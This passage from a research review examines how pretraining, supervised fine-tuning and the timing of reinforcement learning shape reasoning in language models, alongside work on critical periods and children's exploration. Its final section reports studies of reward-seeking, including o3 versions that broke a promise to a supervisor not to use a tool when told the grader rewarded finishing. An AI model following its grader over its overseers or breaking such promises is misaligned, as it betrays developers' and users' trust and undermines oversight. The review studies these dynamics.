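Here y is a random response to the prompt x from the training data, π is its probability in the data, and π̂ is its probability in the model. The result is the share of responses that are at least N times less likely in the model than in the data, so lower is better. Suppose a method accounts for 10% of the responses to a problem in the data but only 0.1% of the model's. The ratio is 100, so the method counts as missing when N is 50 tries but not when N is 200.

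They prove that best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, works if and only if the value is low. They have no such proof for RL methods such as GRPO, and write only that researchers think some form of coverage is necessary.

Chen and colleagues argue that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage even when the usual measures of its success look bad. Suppose one response in 1,000 uses an unusual method, and a model is trained on 500 responses. There is a 61% chance that none of them uses the method, in which case a model that exactly matched its training data would give the method a probability of zero. KL divergence, the standard measure of mismatch, would then be infinite, even though the model would miss only 0.1% of all responses. In a graph-reasoning task, however, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage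 sometimes got worse, so the model that best predicts text isn't always the best one from which to start RL.

### Knowing every step but never finishing

A model can master each part of a solution and still lack coverage of the whole. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applied in that order, they turn 52341 into 23415 and then 53415. The test problems required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and a program checked every step.

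Some models learned the two operations only separately, and others also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined them. All then went through the same RL. The table gives pass@1 before and after RL, with the post-RL figure averaged over three runs.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
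| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The models in the first row carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 tries each. RL didn't improve two of them. It did improve the Gemma model, which Qu found had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 tries before RL. Those rare successes were enough for RL to build on, although the model's pass@64 after RL was only 50%, barely above its pass@1. That would happen if some of the three runs learned the task and others didn't, so RL may also be unreliable when it starts with so few successes.

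A hundred examples made a large difference because they let the model occasionally succeed at a search that had been almost impossible. RL then made the model more consistent and also expanded the set of problems it could solve. For the Qwen3 model with 100 examples, pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, rose from 18% to 48%.

However, testing each skill separately didn't fully predict the effect of RL. Other models practised the first operation by itself but saw the second only in 300 examples that combined the two. They almost never performed the second operation correctly by itself, yet RL raised their pass@1 on the combined problems from under 1% to between 17% and 40%.

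### Starting RL after 4 billion tokens

Language models learn from much messier text than digit strings. Bansal and colleagues ran experiments to measure how little ability a model needs before RL can help. They describe *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* as one of two papers arguing that such a minimum exists.

Researchers pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about 60% of them high-quality web text and 20% mathematics. They saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during pretraining and trained each one further in different ways. Some runs used reinforcement learning (RL) alone, with a reward for the right final answer and a small one for the right format. Others used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one worked solution per problem, either alone or followed by RL. Each run continued until the model stopped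 improving.

On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, RL raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens, 8% of the planned pretraining. From 10 billion tokens on, direct RL scored higher on pass@1 than SFT alone and about the same as SFT followed by RL, although the model never saw a worked solution during RL.

The 18% figure comes from a successful run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs that differed only in their random seed failed to improve. Bansal and colleagues show one failure in which the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in the successful run, but the model earned little beyond the formatting reward on held-out problems, and its pass@32 on GSM8K got worse. By 10 billion tokens, the outcome no longer depended on the seed.

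Some of the gain may also come from learning how to answer questions at all. The researchers gave the untouched checkpoints, which couldn't follow instructions reliably, eight worked examples in the prompt and gave the trained models none. This produced the best results they could get from the checkpoints, but a model that can copy the layout of eight examples may still handle questions less well than one that has practised answering thousands.

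### Does SFT cause the sharpening?

Running RL directly on a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, so it expanded what the model could solve. When SFT came first, it raised both measures, and then RL raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SFT, not RL, limits exploration. They suggest that a model that has already seen solutions to the same problems mainly refines them, while a model that hasn't must find its own.

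A less dramatic reading of the results is that the order of the stages affected the final model less than it affected how much each stage contributed. From 10 billion tokens on, both routes ended at about the same pass@32. RL added less after SFT because SFT had already supplied much of the gain.

Pass@32 may also allow too few tries to reveal the kind of loss that Yue and colleagues found. Still, the experiments show that RL can widen the range of problems a half-trained model solves within 32 tries, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that reward narrows what a learner can do.

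When SFT used all of the problem collection's worked solutions, about 23 per problem, it beat both direct RL and SFT followed by RL at pass@8 and pass@32. Training on such varied solutions can teach a model methods that it would rarely find by itself. The researchers consider this approach unrealistic for most subjects because good solutions are expensive to collect.

SFT lowered scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, even with all 23 solutions, while direct RL left them almost unchanged. Early reward on a narrow set of problems therefore didn't make the model lose its general abilities, at least as measured by these benchmarks.

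### Harder problems need the right text first

On MATH, a test of competition problems, direct RL still improved the checkpoints but never matched SFT followed by RL. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, scored higher before and after RL but gained no more from RL than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text to the small model's pretraining worked much better. Direct RL then matched SFT alone and came closer to SFT followed by RL.

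The enriched model was also trained on 60 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, so the amount of text differed as well as its content. The content is probably the better explanation, since the larger model's extra capacity added so little to the gain from RL.

Sampling more answers during RL did not make up for a lack of preparation. In separate runs on grade-school problems, training with 64 answers per problem ended with about the same result as training with 5, even on problems that the starting model solved in no more than 8 of 64 tries. With 64 answers, the model learned more from each problem, but training used more computing.

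Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the earlier text much more tightly. A program wrote all their word problems, setting the number of operations each solution needed and putting the same kinds of arithmetic in different contexts, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. An answer counted only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses. The models had 100 million parameters and read 10 billion tokens of these problems.

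In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL then used problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On the familiar problems, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, because the model could already solve nearly all of them in 128 tries.

On longer problems, RL did extend what the model could solve, provided that the practice problems were difficult but still within its reach. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42%. The pretrained model had almost never solved the longest ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL brings real gains when pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems are at the edge of the model's competence. This would explain why researchers find sharpening when they test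 models on familiar mathematics but expansion on new kinds of problems.

Their results on unfamiliar contexts come closest to testing breadth. They pretrained models mostly on problems in one context and added different amounts of the simplest problems, with two operations, from a second. RL then used both contexts equally, with up to 20 operations. When the second context had made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model's skills didn't transfer to it during RL. With 1%, the model learned to solve problems in the second context even at 20 operations.

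### Mid-training as preparation

Mid-training lets developers add the missing experience shortly before RL. Zhang and colleagues split a fixed amount of computing between this further prediction training and RL, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. On problems of that length, models did best when all or most of the computing went to prediction. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, a larger share of RL worked better, but mid-training followed by RL still beat RL alone by 10.8%.

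This result supports showing a model worked examples before rewarding it, but not a longer period of broad learning. The mid-training data were narrower than the pretraining data and closely resembled the problems used in RL. They helped because they were relevant, like the extra mathematics in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. No model had RL before mid-training, so the result also can't show what reversing the order would do.

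Developers of coding models already prepare them this way. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trained models on up to 500 billion tokens of software repositories, proposed code changes and build logs between pretraining and SFT. After identical SFT, one model solved 64.5% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, compared with 60.7% without the extra training.

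They kept records of AI agents at work to 10–15% of the mixture, partly because very long training on such examples can reduce what a model later gains from RL. They report seeing this effect in their own models. However, they measured the reported gains after SFT, so the results don't show that mid-training made the later RL more effective.

### Rewarding better predictions

A model can also earn rewards without finding a complete solution. Two methods reward it for thinking about ordinary text before it predicts the next token.

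In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model writes out some reasoning and then names the next token. It earns 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 otherwise. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, instead reward a thought c by how much it improves the prediction:

r(c) = log p(next token | text so far, c) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without thinking. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 20%, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the thought lowers the probability, the reward is negative. The model can therefore learn from a thought that helps only a little, even when its best guess is still wrong.

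Both methods introduced reward late in training, despite having "pretraining" in their names. Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and trained it on text from only 4,428 competition problems. Hatamizadeh and colleagues started one experiment with a finished base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and another with a 12-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 19.8 trillion of a planned 20 trillion tokens. Neither set of experiments shows that a model can learn from reward near the beginning of pretraining.

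Dong and colleagues' model predicted 23.8% of difficult tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model when it predicted without reasoning. After further RL on 256 problems with checkable answers, it scored 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the original model after the same RL. A third version, which had continued ordinary prediction training on the same competition text before the RL, scored only 13.0%. This version is a poor comparison because the extra prediction training had cut its score from 51.2% to 10.7% before the RL began, probably by damaging its habit of reasoning.

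In a better comparison by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 36.0% on mathematics and science tests after 1 billion tokens of RLP, and 30.9% after ordinary prediction on the same tokens. RLP uses far more computing per token, so they also ran ordinary prediction on 35 times as much text to compensate. RLP still scored about 5 points higher, on a slightly different average.

The RLP paper says the benefits "compound" with later training, but the lead shrank in percentage points. On Qwen3-1.7B, RLP's lead fell from 5.2 points to 2.6 after both versions went through the same SFT and RL. On the larger model, its lead over the version with only ordinary pretraining fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. The later stages apparently taught the other models much of what RLP had taught early, so most of the early advantage came from learning the same things sooner. A lead of two or three points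 is still worth having.

### Taking turns or running together

Researchers have also tried to combine imitation and reward in a single stage. Several of these methods seemed to outperform SFT followed by RL, but Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the apparent advantage to bugs in the software used for the comparisons.

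Training programs save memory by processing a batch of examples in several parts and then combining the corrections to the model. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, passed on only the corrections from the first part. OpenRLHF, another training program, gave too much weight to the tokens in short answers when it averaged the error. Both bugs weakened supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the mixed methods ran on other software that the DeepSpeed bug didn't affect. Fixing both raised the average SFT score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.3 to 54.0.

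With working software, the ordinary sequence won on mathematics by a clear margin.

| Average score on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best of five mixed methods | 53.2 | 21.5 |

Coverage probably explains why the gap is much larger for Llama, which was pretrained on less mathematics. After SFT, Llama earned about 60% of the possible reward from the first step of RL. The two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran on it began near zero, when the model had almost no successes of its own to learn from, and never passed 30% in 500 steps.

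The result doesn't rule out mixing the signals later. Nobody in this comparison applied a mixed method to a model that had already gone through proper SFT, and Limozin and colleagues say this might help. One mixed method also beat the ordinary sequence on science and general-knowledge questions, 62.5 to 59.9. Mixing also moves the reward to the start of the stage, so the comparison changes both when reward begins and whether the two signals overlap.

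Bansal and colleagues found some benefit from running SFT and RL together. At each step, they computed one update from SFT and one from RL, then moved the model by the average. This gave a higher pass@32 at every checkpoint than any other route with one worked solution per problem, and it preserved the model's general abilities. However, pass@1 was lower than with SFT or RL alone. Limozin and colleagues measured how often a single answer was right, so the two results can both be true. Simultaneous training may keep a wider range of solutions but make any single answer less reliable.

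### One objective from start to finish

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, use the same objective for prediction and reward. Their RL discards the model's wrong answers and trains it to predict the tokens of its correct ones, as if they were ordinary text. Each correct answer is weighted by one divided by the share of answers that were correct. If two of eight are right, each counts four times, so a problem the model rarely solves gets as much total weight as one it always solves. Because the objective stays the same, training in separate stages is a special case in which the mixture of data changes abruptly.

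One experiment compared staged and unified training, both of which introduced reward after pretraining. It used a 124-million-parameter model, 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked reasoning puzzles. In staged training, the model read the general text, then the puzzle solutions, and then did RL on puzzles that combined the steps in new ways. In unified training, the last part of pretraining included the puzzle solutions, which appeared again alongside the RL.

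Before RL, the best staged model did better on the standard puzzles than any of the best unified models. After the same number of RL updates, the best unified models were more accurate than the staged one, including on puzzles larger than any they had trained on. Chen and colleagues also found that the model that did best at the end of prediction training didn't learn the most from reward.

Some versions of unified training used more compute, and its advantage was less consistent when Song and colleagues compared models at equal compute. On puzzles of the sizes used in training, staged training was more accurate at intermediate compute budgets, and unified training was more accurate at the largest budgets. On larger, unseen puzzles, unified training had the best accuracy and pass@16 at almost every budget.

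The search for good settings also favoured unified training. Song and colleagues tried 25 combinations of data for it but only six versions of staged training, and the best of 25 tends to beat the best of six even if the methods are equally good. Each result is an average of two runs.

Mixing more clearly helped the models retain what they had learned. Before RL, the unified models did about as well on general benchmarks as a model that had seen no puzzles, while even the staged model that forgot least did worse. In another experiment, a 0.76-billion-parameter model was trained with RL on mathematics, with a small share of mid-training text mixed in. It was then worse at coding than a staged model, but better after both had the same RL on coding. The version with the largest share of text, 5%, did best.

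In the proposed parallel with childhood, broad learning ends before the pursuit of reward begins. Continuing to train on some varied text during RL departs from that order. It is closer to the computer methods Gopnik mentions that keep alternating between exploring and exploiting.

### Going back to broad learning

Of these experiments, only those of Bansal and colleagues vary the start of RL across most of pretraining. They show how little pretraining a model needs before reward becomes useful. But no checkpoint returned to pretraining after RL began, so the experiments don't test whether early reward would change what a model learns from the rest of the text.

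The worry about early reward is that a learner will settle on whatever earns it and stop taking in anything else. Developers choose what a model reads, so early RL couldn't keep the model away from evidence as a learning trap does. RL might still make the model's habits harder to change, so that it learns less from the text it reads afterward. Or later training on prediction might erase the effects of RL.

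To test whether the timing of reward matters, researchers could train two models on the same 50 billion tokens with the same amount of RL. One would undergo RL after 10 billion tokens, by which point RL works reliably, and then resume pretraining. The other would undergo RL at the end. Whichever training came last would have an advantage, so both models would need the same short round of RL before the test. The learning rate would also have to follow the same schedule over the shared text, or the models would differ in plasticity as well as in when they first received reward.

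## Tests of how lasting early learning is

The experiments on language models don't show whether early reward would make a model harder to teach later. Research on related problems in smaller networks has found several ways early training can limit later learning. The evidence on children is much less direct, because nobody can assign a child a harsh or comfortable start in life.

### Networks that start with blurred images

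A kitten that grows up with one eye covered can permanently lose much of the sight in that eye. Biologists call the early window when this can happen a critical period. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for one in artificial neural networks.

Researchers trained a network to name the objects in small photographs, 32 pixels wide. To imitate a cataract, they first shrank each photograph to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. After a number of epochs, or passes through the training images, they switched to the sharp photographs for another 160 epochs. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up making many more errors than one trained only on sharp photographs, up to three times as many.

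In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. The harm peaked around epoch 30, when an ordinary network was improving fast, and a late blur did little or no harm. Since every network saw the same amount of blur, the timing must have made the difference.

The damage also depended on what was wrong with the early training data. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs or shuffled labels recovered completely. Pure noise did less lasting harm than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but blurred images train it to treat photographs as having no fine detail. The layers that normally process such detail stayed underdeveloped even after the network began training on sharp images.

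A falling learning rate can't fully explain critical periods, because networks trained with a constant learning rate also had them. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports critical periods even in networks whose layers only add up weighted inputs.

These experiments support giving a learner rich data early. They didn't test when reward should begin, because the networks never chose an action or received a reward.

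### Too much practice on the first few steps

Many RL agents have no pretraining and pursue reward from the start. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that such an agent can learn too much from its first experiences. Their agent controlled a simulated four-legged robot and normally updated its network once per step. In the test condition, it collected 100 data points, updated its network 100,000 times on them, and then trained normally. After almost a million new data points, it still hadn't recovered.

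Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would train a robot that way in practice. But an agent that made nine updates per step throughout training also did badly. To find out why, they gave the data it had collected to an untrained network of the same design, which quickly learned to run almost as well as possible.

The failing agent therefore had the evidence it needed but couldn't learn from it. Adults in the zaff game instead lacked evidence, and many more of them found the rule once the researchers supplied it. A learner that seems stuck in its early habits may need new evidence, or it may need to change in some way before evidence can help.

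To remedy this, Nikishin and colleagues reset the last layers of the network, or sometimes the whole network, at regular intervals while keeping the stored data. On a set of simulated movement tasks, this raised one algorithm's typical score from 501 to 656 and another's from 569 to 762. Deleting the stored data as well made the agents much worse. The method works because a program, unlike a person, can discard what it learned to do and still keep an exact record of what happened.

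### Networks that gradually stop learning

A network can lose its ability to learn even without a bad start. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and the tasks didn't get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By about the 2,000th task, they did no better, or barely better, than a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values.

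In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues taught a network 100 categories, adding five at a time. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, so its earlier learning helped. After 40 categories the advantage began to reverse, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

Reward training can do similar damage even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant learning to walk improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and by 20 million steps it failed every time. Most of the units in its network had stopped responding. The ant learned with PPO, an algorithm that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. Language models may not suffer the same collapse, and Dohare and colleagues note that testing large models systematically would be too expensive.

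Several methods reduced the loss of plasticity. One penalises large weights. Another does this and also adds small random changes to the weights at every step. The most effective, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a tiny share of the network's least-used units. Networks trained with these methods kept learning through thousands of tasks, so learning a lot doesn't have to make a network lose plasticity. Two of the methods add randomness to the network's weights, which preserves its ability to change without making the agent's choices more random.

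### Longer pretraining can make knowledge more fragile

For language models, the closest evidence comes from varying the length of pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining were always better. Afterwards, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, which put it level with a model pretrained on only 1.5 trillion.

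All the checkpoints came from one run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. They then added the same amount of random noise to every model's weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the noise damaged its ability to predict text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer.

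An overtrained language model has almost the opposite problem from a network past its critical period. The network can't change enough to benefit from better data, while the language model loses too much of what it knew when it changes. Smaller updates protect the old knowledge but also limit how much the language model can learn.

A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. The small model began to decline at about 2,500. If the same ratio mattered at both sizes, which nobody has established, the larger model would begin to decline at about 17 trillion tokens.

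Springer and colleagues left RL for future work, but it may do less harm than SFT. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, SFT on mathematics lowered scores on other subjects, while direct RL left them almost unchanged.

### What "critical period" means in a brain

Biologists attribute critical periods in animals to biochemical changes that open and close windows of plasticity. Experience also affects the timing: keeping an animal in the dark can make the window last longer. A network has no such chemistry, and it keeps all its connections throughout training. Its critical period is the part of training when bad data do lasting harm.

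Achille and colleagues nevertheless suspect a common cause. They measured how much a small change to the weights would alter a network's output. This sensitivity rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the harm done by blur followed roughly the same curve. The density of connections in a macaque's visual cortex also rises and then falls. The researchers suggest that brains may prune connections because learning has already settled. If so, the pruning that Gopnik describes would be an effect of narrower learning, not its cause. The similar curves are weak evidence for this, though, since many processes rise and then fall.

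Covering a kitten's eye for 10 to 12 days is enough to change its visual cortex if the timing is right, whereas Gopnik's theory covers a whole childhood. Vision also differs from reasoning about causes. Adults who wear goggles that turn the world upside down soon adapt, much as the networks recovered from upside-down photographs. Adults' expectations about machines may be just as reversible, since many adults identified the right rule when they had good evidence or a clear choice of rules.

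"Permanent" also means something different for a network than for a child. The damage in Achille and colleagues' network lasted through 160 epochs of further training, but a developer could start over with new weights and train on sharp images.

### Early adversity and children's exploration

If childhood protects exploration, children who grow up with less protection might explore less. Gopnik and Willem Frankenhuis made a similar argument in 2023, proposing that early hardship adjusts how a child learns. On this view, a child whose life is dangerous may never benefit from a long period of exploration, and so does better to start exploiting sooner. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to examine this argument in *Family context, directed and random exploration profiles, and child socioemotional functioning*.

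In the lever example, when the known lever pays 60% of the time, one trial of the unknown lever is worthwhile only if the player expects more than three pulls after it. If some danger has a one in ten chance of ending the game after each pull, she can expect nine more pulls after the trial and should explore. If the chance is one in two, she can expect only one more and should stay with the lever she knows.

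Li and colleagues recruited 243 families with preschoolers and recorded their income. Two years later, the children, then nearly 7, played a game with three trees. One tree hid cherries 70% of the time and the other two 15% of the time each, and halfway through the 120 choices the best tree changed without warning. The researchers estimated each child's temperature and uncertainty bonus, then sorted 214 children into three groups by these two estimates and the number of cherries they found.

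About one child in seven belonged to a group that made highly random choices and got few cherries. Children whose families had received more public assistance were more likely to be in this group instead of the one with the most directed exploration. Parents' earnings made no detectable difference.

These children chose more haphazardly than the others, so the result is not a sign of early exploitation. Li and colleagues had allowed that hardship could lead to either more exploitation or more random exploration, so their theory could fit very different results. The random choices may also have been errors rather than exploration, since teachers reported more attention problems in this group.

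Bass and Bonawitz pooled toy experiments and found that children from poorer areas played in more varied ways, even after accounting for age. They suggest that children with fewer toys at home might explore a new one more, or that children from different backgrounds might interpret an adult's demonstration differently. However, their income figures are for neighbourhoods rather than individual families, and a similar comparison by local education level showed no significant difference.

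In both studies, disadvantage was associated with more varied behaviour, but the researchers could not show that the variety helped either group. Other studies suggest the opposite relationship. For example, Li and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Lloyd and colleagues in which adults who had faced more adversity as children explored less in a foraging game. The relationship may depend on the task, the kind of hardship, or both.

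None of these correlations shows that early pressure to exploit causes narrower learning. Poor and better-off families also differ in schooling, health, stress and the way adults teach. An inherited attention problem could both reduce a parent's earnings and make a child's choices noisier. Even if poverty did change how children explore, the cause might be bad sleep or worry rather than pressure to exploit, because a preschooler in a poor family rarely has to earn her own food. Wente's results with low-income Peruvian children are also evidence against a simple effect of poverty.

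Li and colleagues tested each child on the game only once, so they couldn't see anyone shift from exploring to exploiting. A stronger study would give extra money to randomly chosen families and test all the children several times over the following years, using both toys and reward games.

### Whether learned goals last

Early training might also leave a model with lasting tendencies, such as honesty. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that RL can strengthen a trait without rewarding it directly, if the trait tends to accompany good answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers have the trait, and 60% of those earn a reward, compared with 40% of the rest. If training reproduced answers in proportion to their rewards, the trait's share would rise from 20% to 27%. The share would stay at zero if no answer had the trait to begin with.

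Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which a model's starting point after pretraining influences what RL strengthens. For example, a familiar method can crowd out an unusual one. But these are mathematical arguments and simulations, and they don't guarantee that a tendency from pretraining will survive, because even a common trait declines if answers without it score better. To test this on a real model, researchers could instil the same behaviour early in one pretraining run and late in another, then give both the same RL.

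*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined reward-seeking, a tendency that grew during RL. A reward-seeking model does what it expects its grader (the program that scores its answers) to reward, even when users or developers want something else. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

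Each copy then worked on a programming task that required a certain tool, but had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often the copies broke this promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points earlier in the run and 78 points late in it. The trend was similar, on average, when the preferences concerned harmless programming style choices. When the documents instead set users against company leaders, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run, so the later versions weren't simply more responsive to everything they read.

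These results come from a single RL run and mostly from programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after RL and didn't find the effect. The effect may depend on how much RL a model gets, or what kind.

The design also reverses the usual order of training, because each copy read about 20 million tokens of ordinary-looking text after RL. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time after one set of documents and 9% after the other, so RL hadn't stopped it from learning from text. Its tendency to follow the grader survived this training and determined how the new information affected its behaviour. But 20 million tokens is tiny compared with pretraining, and longer training on varied text might weaken the tendency.

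Højmark and colleagues describe following the grader's preferences as a general strategy that scores well in many environments, and *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Suppose a developer divides 1,000 updates equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind benefits from 10 updates, while a strategy that works on every kind can benefit from all 1,000. If there were only one kind of task, both could benefit from all 1,000. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified model to show that enough task variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

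The same reasoning applies to good general strategies, such as checking one's work or doing what the user asks. Variety alone doesn't determine which strategy a model learns. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model whose goal is to please its grader and one whose goal is to help behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Adding more such tasks can't separate them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test such arguments with a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL.

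*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) reports that models handle new problems better after RL if they first saw more diverse worked examples. This variety may have a different effect from variety in the RL tasks, because it gives RL more methods to choose from, whereas varied tasks affect which methods earn rewards most widely. The paper suggests counting the distinct methods a model uses before and after RL, which would also show how many of the early methods survive.
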